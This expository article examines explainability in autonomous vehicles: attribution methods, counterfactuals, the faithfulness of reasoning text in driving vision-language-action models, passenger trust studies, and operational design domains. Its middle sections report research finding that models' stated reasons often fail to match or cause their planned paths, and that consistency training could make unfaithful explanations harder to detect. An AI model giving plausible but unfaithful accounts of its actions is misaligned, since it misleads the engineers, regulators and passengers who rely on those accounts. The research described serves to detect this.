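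A justification is a reason why an action was right, whether or not that reason caused the action. If a car runs a red light because its software mistook a reflection for a green light, there is an explanation but no justification. Having a justification but no explanation is more troublesome, because a good justification can be mistaken for an explanation.

The requirement "the vehicle must be explainable" is too vague for an inspector to check. IEEE 7001, the 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), addresses a similar problem by dividing transparency into levels from 0 to 5. It has a separate scale for each audience, including users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. For users, level 1 is roughly a manual with example situations, and level 2 adds interactive training. At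 level 3, a user can ask why the system has just done something and get a brief, immediate answer. At level 4, the user can ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation, and at level 5 the system provides a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs.

The standard leaves the choice of level to others. A city could require level 3 for taxi passengers, and an assessor could then take a ride, ask the question and see whether they get an answer. Checking that the answer is true is much harder, and a careless assessor might accept a button that always produced "slowing for traffic".

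### Five ways to explain one braking taxi

Suppose a driverless taxi approaches a delivery van parked on the right with its hazard lights flashing. A woman is standing at the kerb beside the van. The taxi brakes hard. It runs on an end-to-end network that turns each camera image $x$ into a number $f(x)$ between 0 and 1, and it brakes whenever the number is above 0.5. Here $f(x)$ is 0.9. The network responds mainly to the flashing lights, because the human drivers in its training data usually braked near them. Most people would instead assume that the taxi braked for the woman.

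An attribution map shows which parts of the image influenced the output most. To make one, a program either changes each pixel slightly and measures the effect on $f(x)$, or covers one small patch at a time and records how far $f(x)$ falls. It then colours the image by the size of the effect. Here the map is bright over the back of the van and fainter over the woman, so an engineer can rule out a shadow on the road as the main cause. But the map doesn't show whether the network responded to the lights or to the gap from which a child might run. Some methods also highlight anything with a sharp outline. To check for this, an engineer can scramble the network's weights and draw the map again. If the map looks much the same, it contains little information about what the network had learned.

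A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the scene that would have altered the action:

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \leq 0.5$$

The function $d$ measures how far the changed scene $x'$ is from the real one. Suppose an engineer edits the image to remove the woman, the flashing lights, or both, and runs the network on each version:

| $f(x)$ | Hazard lights on | Hazard lights off |
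|---|---|---|
| Woman at the kerb | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| No woman | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The taxi still brakes if the woman is not there, but it drives on if she is there and the hazard lights are off. The explanation is therefore "the taxi would not have braked if the hazard lights had been off". This kind of explanation suits the way people ask about decisions. Agents Lab's *Cars that Explain*, which describes a conversational system called XAVI, includes questions about why a car did one thing instead of another.

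Choosing $d$ is difficult. If it counts pixels, the smallest change may be a faint speckle that no human would notice, which is useful to an engineer as evidence of fragility but does not explain the decision to a passenger. If it counts objects, someone has to decide whether switching off the lights is a smaller change than moving the van. Several counterfactuals can also be true at once, and a company might prefer to publish the one that suits it.

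A system has readable intermediate outputs only if engineers build them in. Zablocki's slides distinguish explaining a finished black box from designing a transparent model, and building in such outputs belongs to the second approach. The taxi's software might list a stationary van 18 metres ahead and a pedestrian at 20 metres with a 5% chance of stepping out. In a modular system the planner works from that list, but if an end-to-end network produces it as a by-product, the braking decision may not depend on it. Even an accurate list would then be a poor explanation of why the taxi stopped.

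A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates the network near one scene. Engineers create many variations $x_i$ of the scene, run the network on each, and fit a simple function $g$ to the results, with more weight $\pi(x_i)$ on variations that resemble the original:

$$\min_{g} \sum_i \pi(x_i)\,\bigl(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

If they give the four versions in the table equal weight, and write $w = 1$ when the woman is present and $h = 1$ when the lights are on, the best straight-line fit is

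$$g(w, h) = 0.125 + 0.15\,w + 0.65\,h$$

This is never off by more than 0.025, and it shows that the lights matter more than four times as much as the woman. But it holds only for this street, and it can include only the factors the engineers thought of varying. If they had varied only the woman and the weather, they would have missed the lights.

A vehicle can explain its decisions in words through a commentary. In the SAX project (Sense-Assess-eXplain), led from Oxford, an expert driver thought aloud while driving a research vehicle through a city, and sensors recorded the surroundings. According to the University of York, which ran a programme that supported the work, the researchers used the recordings to work out what a good explanation requires, then generated natural-language explanations that met some of those requirements. Agents Lab also suggests using sounds, such as a pitch that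 changes with the speed limit.

Expert drivers can show us what kinds of explanation people find intelligible, but not what goes on in a network. An expert driving the taxi would probably have said "slowing down, there's a pedestrian by the van". A program that learned to talk like her might produce the same sentence, and everyone in the taxi would find it convincing even if it didn't describe what the network had done.

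### Driving models that write out their reasoning

In 2025 and 2026, researchers built commentary into the driving model itself. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and produces both text and a path for the car. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, which has ten billion parameters, first generates a short reasoning trace, such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red", and then the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. Other models produce several steps of reasoning, or a series of questions and answers about the scene.

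Because the text comes before the path, it looks like the reasoning that produced the path. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish between functional reasoning, which improves the driving, and faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that selected the action. Generating text about the scene might improve the path, for instance by giving the network more computation, even if the particular words made no difference.

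According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving, so some developers move the reasoning into the network's hidden states. The car may drive just as well, but it no longer produces written reasoning that people can check.

### How researchers test faithfulness

The most direct test is to change the stated reason and see whether the action changes with it. Foutter and colleagues give a strict definition. For a trace with a single step $z$, it comes down to

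$$P(a \mid do(z = z'), o) = P(a \mid z')$$

Here $o$ is what the model observes, $a$ is its action, and $do(z = z')$ means that an experimenter overwrites the trace with $z'$. If the experimenter replaces "keep lane" with "turn right" in the trace, the car must turn right whatever its cameras show.

A car should not pass this test completely, because a good model should ignore a sentence that tells it to turn right into a canal. Letting the cameras have some direct influence on the path is therefore a safeguard, although it also means that the text alone can't fully explain the action. The practical question is how much of the action depends on the text.

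Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured how much the reasoning text that four models generate affects the path they plan. They kept the images fixed and edited each model's text. One edit reversed the decision, for example from nudging left around a truck to nudging right. Other edits negated the decision, substituted one from another scene, replaced the text with meaningless tokens, or deleted it. Because a network might react to any change of wording, they also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. They expressed the remaining shift in the path as a share of the shift caused by blanking out the cameras.

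The researchers also tested the models by using an image-editing program to erase the object that the text had given as the reason, along with its shadow and reflections, and then running the model again. If the stated reason for braking is a pedestrian, erasing her should remove both that explanation and the braking, unless there was another reason to brake. In the taxi example, the car would still brake.

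A weaker test checks whether the text and the path agree, without changing either. Agreement is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't establish it, as Foutter and colleagues point out, because the model may compute the path without using the text. For example, the taxi's "slowing for a pedestrian" agrees with its braking whether or not the model used that text to compute the path.

### Do the reasoning traces match the driving?

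Manalu and colleagues first looked at unedited outputs whose text gave a decision to go left or right, and checked which side the path ended on. The last column of the table gives the average effect of rewriting the decision, as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras.

| Model and test set | Path ended on the stated side | Effect of rewriting the decision |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 8% |
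| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | 10% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 19% |

AutoVLA's text nearly always matched its path, but rewriting the text had a fairly small effect on the path. Deleting the text had a much larger effect, so the model depends more on having some text than on what the text means. The text and the path probably agree because both come from the same images and driving instructions. A passenger could use the text to predict which way the car will go and still be wrong to treat it as the cause.

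For the Alpamayo models, the text predicted which side the car would end up on about as well as a coin toss would. This probably makes the models look worse than they are, because a car that nudges left around an obstacle on a road that bends to the right may still end up to the right of where it started. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) warn about this confusion in *Drive the Thoughts*, and they judged by hand whether each path carried out the manoeuvre in the text. They collected 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated copies of real drives. The text reliably described what the car should do in 100 of these, and the path matched the text in 74 of those 100. That is far better than chance, but about a quarter of the sound explanations still did not match what the car was about to do.

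The content of the text does seem to influence Alpamayo 1.5. Rewriting the decision in the text moved the end of the model's path about two metres more, on average, than paraphrasing it did, which is over half the width of a typical lane. Manalu and colleagues call the link between text and path weak because blanking the cameras moved the end by more than nine metres, but blanking the cameras is a far more drastic change than rewriting a decision. Using a simulator benchmark called VLADriveBench, Yu and colleagues concluded that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning shapes its actions but that the reasoning of another model, ORION, does not. Manalu and colleagues also found that reversing ORION's stated decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. This is to be expected, because ORION's planner receives an internal code rather than the words.

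Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report a result in *CausalDriveBench* that seems to conflict with this. They swapped in rationales that called for contradictory behaviour, and Alpamayo 1.5's path stayed the same. They tested only one scene, so the result shows that the text can fail to affect the path, but not how often this happens. Researchers also disagree about why the two Alpamayo models differ. Manalu and colleagues say the older one, R1, had no reinforcement learning, while Yu and colleagues say it had some that was meant to make its text and actions agree.

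An explanation can also fail by describing something that isn't there. Yu and colleagues found the text unreliable in 50 of the 150 outputs they examined, and in 43 of those it contained a claim about the scene that the images didn't support. One trace, for example, justified keeping a distance from a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. The text was reliable in 40 of 52 cases of following another car but in only 16 of 42 lane changes, where reliability was lowest and passengers would most want an explanation. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary driving.

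When Manalu and colleagues erased the object that the text had mentioned, the new text no longer mentioned it, so the text does depend on the camera images. The path didn't always change when the text did. After they erased a stopped truck, one model's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed roughly where it was.

Chembu and colleagues tested more broadly whether such models can tell the causes of a driving decision from other things in the scene. For example, when a car proceeds through a junction on a green light, the light is the reason. A pedestrian waiting at the crossing isn't a reason now but could become one, and a car parked to the side is irrelevant. On 7,285 such questions, the best of 13 models, a general-purpose model rather than a driving model, scored 70.6%, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%, about 34 points below the general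 model on which it is built. Scores below chance partly reflect answers in the wrong format, which counted as errors. Across the models, accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to accuracy in driving (a correlation of −0.1), although 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

### Training models to give better reasons

Foutter and colleagues compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. After reinforcement learning, the driving often improved while the text stayed the same or got worse. They therefore trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether the description follows from the camera image, the stated decision from the description, and the path from the stated decision. They used the results of these checks as a reward for training their own driving model.

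Before this training, all the steps were consistent in 27.7% of outputs on German roads. Rewarding accurate paths alone raised this to 43.4%, and adding Pinocchio's reward raised it to 61.4%. The average path error was about 4% larger than with the accuracy reward alone, a fairly small increase. Google's Gemini scored the outputs, and Pinocchio had also been trained on Gemini's judgments, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce outputs that Gemini scores highly.

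The researchers then edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded to it for the right reason in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes against three. In one scene, Alpamayo generated text stating that it would yield to the cyclist, but its path steered without slowing down. The images were artificial and of a kind the models had never seen, but all the scores are low for situations where somebody could die.

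Training for consistency can also teach a model to produce explanations that fit its actions better but have no more influence on them. The explanations would then be no more faithful, and their unfaithfulness would be harder to detect.

Even unfaithful text can help detect unsafe paths. Yu and colleagues judged the text reliable in 100 cases. The path was unsafe in 7 of the 26 cases where it contradicted the text, and in 2 of the 74 where it matched. A monitor that compares the two during driving could catch some dangerous plans before the car carries them out. The best version of the monitor, which also received the path's position relative to the lanes, still raised many false alarms, and it can't help when the text and the path are wrong together.

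### Does a vehicle have to be explainable?

Some legal scholars argue that the law should require explainability in the design of autonomous vehicles. Engineers can't reliably remove a fault whose cause they can't find, so opaque vehicles stay dangerous for longer. Remote operators and regulators can't tell a justified emergency stop from a malfunction unless they can learn why the vehicle stopped. And an injured person who has to prove that a defect caused her injury may lose a good case because nobody can show how the vehicle reached its decision. On this view, explainability helps determine who bears which risks, and lawmakers shouldn't leave it to manufacturers. The British government, however, left an explainability principle out of its safety principles for self-driving vehicles.

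The opposing view is that tested performance is enough. People took aspirin for decades because it worked, before anyone knew how. If a driverless taxi injures far fewer people than human drivers do, keeping it off the road until someone can explain it will lead to more injuries. Human drivers aren't explainable in the demanding sense either. A man who has hit a cyclist may sincerely say that she came out of nowhere when he was actually distracted. Examiners license people based on how they drive, without requiring them to explain their decisions accurately.

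The comparison with human drivers is a fair argument against demanding perfect explanations, but it has limits. A distracted driver controls one car, while a fault in shared software affects every car in the fleet. Other people also know from experience how drivers get distracted and can allow for it, but they have no such experience with a network that brakes for hazard lights. Investigators can also rerun a network on the same scene with one thing changed, which they can't do with a driver. It seems reasonable to ask more of a machine when its decisions are so much easier to investigate.

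The claim that performance suffices is weakest in situations nobody has tested. Zablocki gives two relevant reasons for wanting explanations: nobody can test every situation, and what a model learns to optimise differs from what people want it to do. The taxi from the example might earn an excellent record in a district where pedestrians mostly step out from behind delivery vans with flashing lights. But when the woman is at the kerb and the lights are off, its braking number is 0.3 and it drives on. Its record would not show this fault until the taxi met such a case. Explanations help testers decide what to try next, but they don't replace testing, since a tester could also have found the fault by trying a pedestrian without a van.

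This argument supports only faithful explanations. If the taxi had reported that it was braking for a pedestrian, its engineers would have been reassured about the situation in which it fails. Requiring a plausible explanation after each manoeuvre could therefore make vehicles less safe than requiring none, and present evidence suggests that many driving models would give explanations that are plausible but not necessarily faithful.

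The argument from oversight is strong for engineers and regulators, who can act on what they learn, and weaker for passengers, who mostly can't. Experiments with people are needed to show whether a running commentary improves a passenger's trust. The argument from liability depends on the law in force. If the manufacturer has to pay whatever the reason for the crash, the injured person needs to prove only what the vehicle did, not why. If she has to prove a defect, a stored sentence such as "braking for a pedestrian" would be poor evidence. It would help her more if the manufacturer had kept the sensor data and the exact software version, because an expert could then rerun the scene with the hazard lights off.

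## What studies of people show about predictability, explanations and trust

Researchers who want to know whether explanations make people trust an autonomous vehicle usually ask them to rate their trust on a scale. Reliance, by contrast, is what people do, such as whether they get into the taxi, step onto the crossing or leave the controls alone. Calibration is harder still to measure, because a researcher has to know when the vehicle would have failed and compare what people did in those cases with what they did in the rest.

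Suppose a researcher shows people a series of traffic scenes and asks each time whether they would leave the driving to the car. The car would crash in half of the scenes.

| Share who let the car drive | Car would cope | Car would crash |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60% | 40% |
| With explanations | 80% | 60% |

The explanations raise overall reliance from 50% to 70%, and would probably raise reported trust too. But people are no better at telling when to rely on the car, since the gap between the columns is 20 points in both rows. If the explanations had instead produced 80% and 20%, calibration would have been much better, but overall reliance would have stayed at 50%, and a study that measured only reliance would have found no effect.

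### Trust before the first ride

*Modeling Dispositional and Initial learned Trust in Automated Vehicles with Predictability and Explainability* (Ayoub, Yang and Zhou, 2020) is a survey study. The predictability and explainability in its title are properties of its statistical model, not of the vehicles. The model predicts fairly well who trusts the vehicles and shows which answers led to each prediction. No question asked how predictable or explainable the vehicles seemed, so the survey can't show how much either quality matters to initial trust, though it does show which other factors are associated with trust.

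The researchers paid people in the United States 20 cents each to answer an online questionnaire, and kept 1,054 of the 1,175 responses after discarding careless ones. About 77% of the respondents had never been in an autonomous vehicle. They rated the vehicles' risks and benefits, their own knowledge, their eagerness to adopt new technology and their feelings about ordinary driving. They also rated their trust on a single seven-point scale, and the researchers used this rating to group them into trust (624 people) or distrust (430). A model made of many small decision trees predicted each person's group from the other answers. It was right 85.5% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing "trust" and 83.1% for logistic regression.

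To find out which answers mattered most to the model, the researchers used Shapley values, which come from game theory. The Shapley value of answer $i$ is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ answers, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out answer $i$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction from that group alone. The formula gives a weighted average of how much the prediction changes when answer $i$ is added to each group of other answers. Perceived benefit mattered most. Perceived risk counted a little more than half as much, and knowledge, eagerness and excitement about driving each counted about a quarter as much. The simple correlation with trust was 0.61 for benefit and −0.37 for risk.

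A Shapley value shows how much a factor contributed to the model's prediction of a person's trust, but it doesn't show why the person trusts the vehicles. Someone who thinks the vehicles are beneficial may trust them for that reason, or may rate the benefits highly because of existing trust, or a liking for new technology may explain both the trust and the rating. A survey taken at one moment would find the same correlation in each case.

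Ayoub and colleagues advise manufacturers to increase trust by giving more people a ride in an autonomous vehicle. They base this on respondents who saw little benefit or a lot of risk, among whom those who had been in an autonomous vehicle trusted the vehicles more. But among respondents who saw large benefits or little risk, those who had been in one trusted them less. Perhaps a ride moderates the views of both enthusiasts and sceptics, which might make their trust better calibrated but would lower it among enthusiasts. Or perhaps people who seek out a ride already differ from those who don't. Researchers would have to assign rides at random to find out.

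### Explanations that reveal errors

Experiments can show what effects explanations have, because researchers control which ones each person hears. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), 39 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each took three simulated drives of about four minutes through a city. A voice announced what the car had detected and why it was acting as it did.

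On one drive the explanations were vague. The voice called a cyclist a "vehicle" and a red light a "traffic sign", so passengers couldn't tell whether the car had identified them correctly. The other two drives had specific explanations, but some were wrong. On one drive, 1 explanation out of 22 was wrong, calling a car a van. On the other, 12 out of 24 were wrong, and the voice might describe a pedestrian as a cyclist or a green light as switched off. The car obeyed the road rules and avoided collisions on all three drives.

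During each drive, participants could press a button whenever the car's decisions or explanations made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. After each drive, they rated their feelings on seven-point scales.

| Average | Vague | Specific, few errors | Specific, many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
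| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

The clearest finding is that many errors made people more anxious than few errors or vague explanations. The effects are modest. Their size can be measured with Kendall's W, which is 0 if participants' rankings of the drives have nothing in common and 1 if everyone ranks them identically. The published statistics give a W of about 0.17 for anxiety, 0.10 for felt safety and 0.08 for the wish to take over.

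The researchers had expected vague explanations to make passengers feel safer, but they found no evidence of this. In the abstract, they claim that vague explanations lowered feelings of safety, but the averages of 4.89 and 4.93 hardly differ. They also used a different route for each kind of explanation, so the routes may account for part of any difference. Every drive included explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations are better than none.

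The "paradox" is that engineers and remote operators need to know about perception errors, while passengers may only find them alarming. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to check that the car was making the right decisions. The anxious passengers may have judged the risk more accurately than the calm ones, because a car that often confuses pedestrians with cyclists has poor perception, and four minutes without a collision is weak evidence that this will never matter.

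The experiment can't settle this, because the researchers made sure the errors never affected the driving. But the vague explanations would have sounded the same whether the car had correctly identified everything or nothing. If passengers feel safe on that basis, their trust isn't calibrated to how well the car perceives its surroundings.

### Wrong explanations for good driving

A larger experiment separated the effect of explanations from that of driving more cleanly. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people in the United States simulated drives lasting 10 to 30 seconds. Each person saw nine situations in three versions that differed only in the car's explanation. For example, when the car braked for a pedestrian, one version explained this accurately. Another gave the right action but said the reason was a cyclist, and the third said the car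 was merging right because of a cyclist, which was wrong on both counts.

Participants said they would rely on the car rather than take control in 36.5% of cases when the explanation was accurate, 24.3% when it described the action correctly but gave the wrong reason, and 16% when both were wrong. Their comfort, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell from 4.6 to 3.5 and 2.7. Their confidence in the car's driving ability also fell, from 5.2 to 3.7 and 2.8, although they had watched the same driving each time. A wrong description of the action lowered this confidence by a further 0.45 points if the announced action would have caused a crash.

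Participants were less comfortable and less willing to rely on the car in situations they considered more dangerous. For a given level of danger, though, they were more willing to rely on it when the driving looked difficult, perhaps because they doubted they could do better themselves. People who already trusted autonomous vehicles, or who thought they knew a lot about them, gave higher ratings. Kaufman (2025) argues from such differences in his dissertation, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, that vehicles should adapt their communication to suit both the passenger and the situation.

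The researchers were surprised that wrong explanations lowered confidence in the driving, but it is reasonable for a passenger to lose confidence. If a car announces that it is merging right while it brakes in a straight line, something in it has gone wrong, and the passenger can't know that the fault is only in the explanation. With current driving models, the fault may well be only there, since their text often doesn't match a perfectly good path. A company that adds unreliable explanations to a safe car could therefore make people trust the car too little.

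Good explanations might also make bad driving look better, which would be more dangerous than bad explanations making good driving look worse. Kaufman and colleagues could not test this, because the car drove well in every situation they analysed. A test of calibration would have needed the three situations they removed, in which the car turned out to speed, cross the centre line or yield improperly.

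The effects would probably differ in size in a real taxi. The average participant was 23.6 years old, many were students, and each watched the same drive three times with different explanations, which makes a wrong explanation easy to notice. They were also watching the road, whereas a passenger reading her phone would not notice that an explanation had called a pedestrian a cyclist. Kaufman and colleagues cite work by Cabitza and colleagues in which people without expertise tended to miss errors in a system's explanations and believe the system anyway.

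### Can explanations help people predict the vehicle?

Omeiza (2022) tested understanding directly in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*. He showed 101 adults in the United Kingdom 24 driving situations as sequences of captioned still images. He made the cars drive on the right and invented road signs so that no participant had an advantage. Each participant saw one kind of caption. "What" captions described the car's action without giving a reason, and "why" captions gave one. "Why not" captions explained why the car had not done something else, and "what if" captions described the outcome of an action.

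Participants then took a 30-question quiz without captions. They had to identify who had broken a rule, predict what the car would do next, and choose the statement that best fitted a scene. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would have earned 7.5 points on average.

| Caption | Participants | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Why not | 24 | 20.2 |
| Why | 27 | 17.8 |
| What | 26 | 16.1 |
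| What if | 24 | 15.5 |

The kind of caption accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores, a substantial effect. It made a significant difference in scenes with collisions or emergency vehicles, but not in ordinary scenes or near misses. The result for near misses is a little discouraging, because that is when a passenger would most want to judge whether the car will cope.

Some of the advantage may come from the content of the explanations rather than their form. The "why not" captions often stated the relevant road rule, and the quiz tested those unfamiliar rules, so participants who had read the rule had an easier task. The total score also combines prediction with two other skills. Still, this experiment comes closer to measuring predictability than any rating of trust does, because its questions had correct answers.

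Omeiza also asked about trust, partly through the statement "I can count on them to be correct all the time". Participants had just seen scenes in which the autonomous car was involved in collisions. These scenes contradicted the statement, but agreeing with it would still have raised a participant's trust score.

### When trust and judgement diverge

Other experiments reviewed by Kaufman and colleagues show more plainly that people can like an explanation without judging the vehicle better. In one of them, a 2015 simulator study, Koo and colleagues told drivers what the car was doing, why, or both. People drove most safely when they heard both, but they preferred to hear only the reason. Developers who followed the drivers' preference would have chosen a less safe explanation.

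Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations, which give the listener no useful information, had positive effects similar to those of real ones. For example, a taxi might announce that it is stopping because its system has decided to stop. This can reassure a passenger without helping her recognise when the taxi is about to fail.

Pedestrians can be affected in a similar way. In a 2021 laboratory study by Faas and colleagues, reviewed in Omeiza's thesis, people watched videos of repeated encounters with autonomous cars, some of which had an external display showing their status or what they were about to do. The displays raised trust, and a malfunction lowered it only briefly. Faas and colleagues also noted that a status display can make pedestrians trust too much, since a pedestrian who knows that a car is driving itself still doesn't know whether it will stop. A message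 about what the car is about to do gives them more information, as long as the car then does it.

Displays of uncertainty have produced more encouraging results. Kunze and colleagues used an animated heartbeat to show operators how uncertain an automated car was. According to Omeiza's thesis, this helped the operators calibrate their trust and made them more aware of the situation. In a related study, a display at the edge of the operators' vision lowered their workload and helped them take over more effectively. These results make sense, because a reason such as "braking for a cyclist" sounds equally convincing whether the car's certainty is high or low. A measure of uncertainty, if accurate, can warn people before the car fails. Such a warning is mainly useful to people who can take over, which passengers in a driverless taxi can't do.

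### Simulators, short rides and self-report

Participants in a simulator know the car can't hurt them, so a simulator leaves out a large part of what researchers want to study. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. People may sit calmly through a drive that would frighten them on a real road, or they may say they would take control because saying so has no consequences.

Self-reports also match behaviour only loosely. In the experiment by Omeiza and colleagues, people who reported more anxiety tended to press the button more often, but the correlation was 0.31, so either measure accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. Participants' anxiety was unrelated to how far their gaze strayed from a reference pattern. But the reference came from one researcher who already knew every route, so the lack of a relationship may be due more to the measure than to the participants.

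Street studies avoid some of these problems. Moore and colleagues (2019) hid the driver of a real car so that it appeared to drive itself. All the pedestrians they watched crossed in front of it without any special signal, and some didn't notice that it seemed to have no driver. They apparently judged the car by its movement, as they would any other. Li and colleagues (2020) found that people in a European study did behave differently when they couldn't see a driver, so the result may not hold everywhere. Both studies measured reliance, but neither could measure how well people judge a self-driving car, because a human was driving.

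Short exposure seriously limits what these studies can show about misplaced trust, because a four-minute drive cannot reproduce the effect of many uneventful trips. Repeated rides might make explanations more useful, as passengers learn what the car's phrases mean, or might lead passengers to ignore them. The nine rides in the Jaguar Land Rover pod trial are better evidence than one video, but they give passengers much less exposure than a year of commuting would.

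A stronger study would let people ride in real vehicles for months, record when they chose to ride or intervene, and compare those choices with the vehicles' performance on each type of road. Since arranging crashes would be unethical, researchers could use harmless failures, such as a missed turning or an unnecessary stop, and ask passengers beforehand where they expected these failures to happen.

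### What the British public asks for

In the experiments, researchers decided what the vehicle would communicate and measured the response. The British government has also asked people what would convince them that a vehicle is safe. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (March 2026), consultants ran six workshops, one for drivers and one for non-drivers in each of Leicester, Stirling and the Norfolk village of Acle. Participants watched a video about automated vehicles, questioned an expert, and sorted cards showing road incidents and types of evidence. The main topic was whether the vehicles should match a "careful and competent" human driver, the minimum that British law sets.

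Participants broadly accepted the "careful and competent driver" standard but found the phrase ambiguous. They became more favourable once they understood it meant someone better than the average driver. Many drivers thought most people already drive carefully and competently, but many non-drivers disagreed and said they felt unsafe on the road. When participants looked at particular incidents, they often assumed a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. An automated vehicle that meets the legal standard could therefore still disappoint people the first time it crashes.

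Participants described good driving in terms of what a driver does, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, and rarely in terms of casualty rates. Those in rural areas thought more about speed and poor visibility, and those in the city thought more about pedestrians. Participants also mentioned common sense and intuition. The consultants infer from this that developers may need to show how their vehicles reach decisions, but it isn't clear that participants were asking for explanations.

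Participants put most trust in independent certification and audits, and in data on real-world safety. They explicitly distrusted information directly from manufacturers, and they wanted the government to set the standard and keep enforcing it after the vehicles were in use. Some said they might never look at the safety data but were still reassured that it was available.

Six workshops can't show how common these opinions are. Their participants had also talked to experts, which most people never will, and the consultants recommend a nationally representative survey. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from June, describes the workshops' support for the standard as moderate and reports that 56% of respondents to an earlier consultation favoured the standard and 39% opposed it. Those respondents chose to take part, so the figures don't represent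 the public either. According to the same paper, a survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that a standard above careful and competent could significantly increase support, although safety wasn't a priority for many respondents.

The workshop participants were in effect asking for accreditation more than for explanations. But a certificate, like a soothing voice in a taxi, can reassure people about an unsafe vehicle. It reassures them whether or not the assessors did their work well, so trust in certified vehicles is calibrated only if unsafe vehicles fail the assessment.

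## Approving a vehicle for a defined operating domain

Participants in the British workshops asked for independent certification, but official approval may apply to a vehicle design, the company that operates the vehicle, or only the people who inspect it.

### Types of approval

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in a British town. Several bodies would make decisions about the service, or about one another.

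| Decision | What it confirms | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | A product, process or organisation meets a stated set of requirements | Usually an independent body that the company pays |
| Type approval | A design of vehicle meets the technical standards, which covers every vehicle built to that design | The Vehicle Certification Agency |
| Authorisation | A vehicle can drive itself safely and legally in stated places and circumstances | The Secretary of State for Transport |
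| Operator licence | A company is fit to oversee journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is in charge | The government, through a licensing scheme |
| Accreditation, in the narrow sense | A certifier or test laboratory is competent to do its work | The United Kingdom Accreditation Service |

Engineers who write standards use "accreditation" only in the narrow sense. The accreditation service inspects laboratories and certifiers, not taxis. Its work still matters to passengers because the company usually chooses and pays its certifier, and a certificate from an incompetent certifier provides little assurance.

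In the argument about trust, accreditation has the wider meaning of official permission to drive within a stated domain. Traditional type approval falls short of this because it can establish that a car has excellent brakes, but not that the car will use them when a child runs out. An operator licence also falls short, since a well-run company can operate a bad vehicle. In Britain, the authorisation comes closest to the wider meaning because it combines a judgement about driving with a statement of where and when that judgement applies.

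### What an operational design domain contains

J3016 defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is specifically designed to function. Each feature has its own ODD, so one car can have a motorway feature and a parking feature with quite different domains. The car may drive perfectly well outside a feature's ODD, but nobody has promised that it will.

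ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, divides the conditions in a written ODD into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements (the traffic and the vehicle itself). A short ODD for the imaginary taxi service might look like this.

| Category | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery: zone | A mapped area of the town centre | School streets at opening and closing times |
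| Scenery: drivable area | Paved roads with limits up to 30 mph | Motorways, flooded roads |
| Scenery: junctions | Signalled junctions, small roundabouts | Junctions with more than five arms |
| Scenery: structures | Bridges, pedestrian crossings, short roadworks | Tunnels, railway crossings |
| Environment: weather | Rain up to 5 mm per hour | Snow, heavier rain |
| Environment: particulates | Mist with at least 100 metres of visibility | Thicker fog, smoke |
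| Environment: illumination | Daylight, and night on lit streets | Unlit streets at night |
| Environment: connectivity | Working mobile data link | Link lost for more than 10 seconds |
| Dynamic: traffic | Cars, cyclists, pedestrians, emergency vehicles | Processions, livestock |
| Dynamic: own vehicle | Up to 30 mph, up to four passengers | Towing |

The table doesn't mention hail, so it also needs a rule for conditions it leaves out. If the car may drive in any condition the table doesn't exclude, it will drive in hail even though nobody considered it. If the car may drive only in conditions the table permits, it will stop for hail, but adding all the harmless conditions to the table will take years. An authority worried about rare situations has good reason to insist on the second rule.

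A car may also fail in a combination of conditions that it can handle separately. If the condition in each of the ten rows is either well within its limit or close to it, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. A car that handles rain by day and lit streets on a dry night may still miss a cyclist when wet tarmac reflects the street lamps. An ODD that lists conditions one at a time would permit that combination even if nobody had assessed it.

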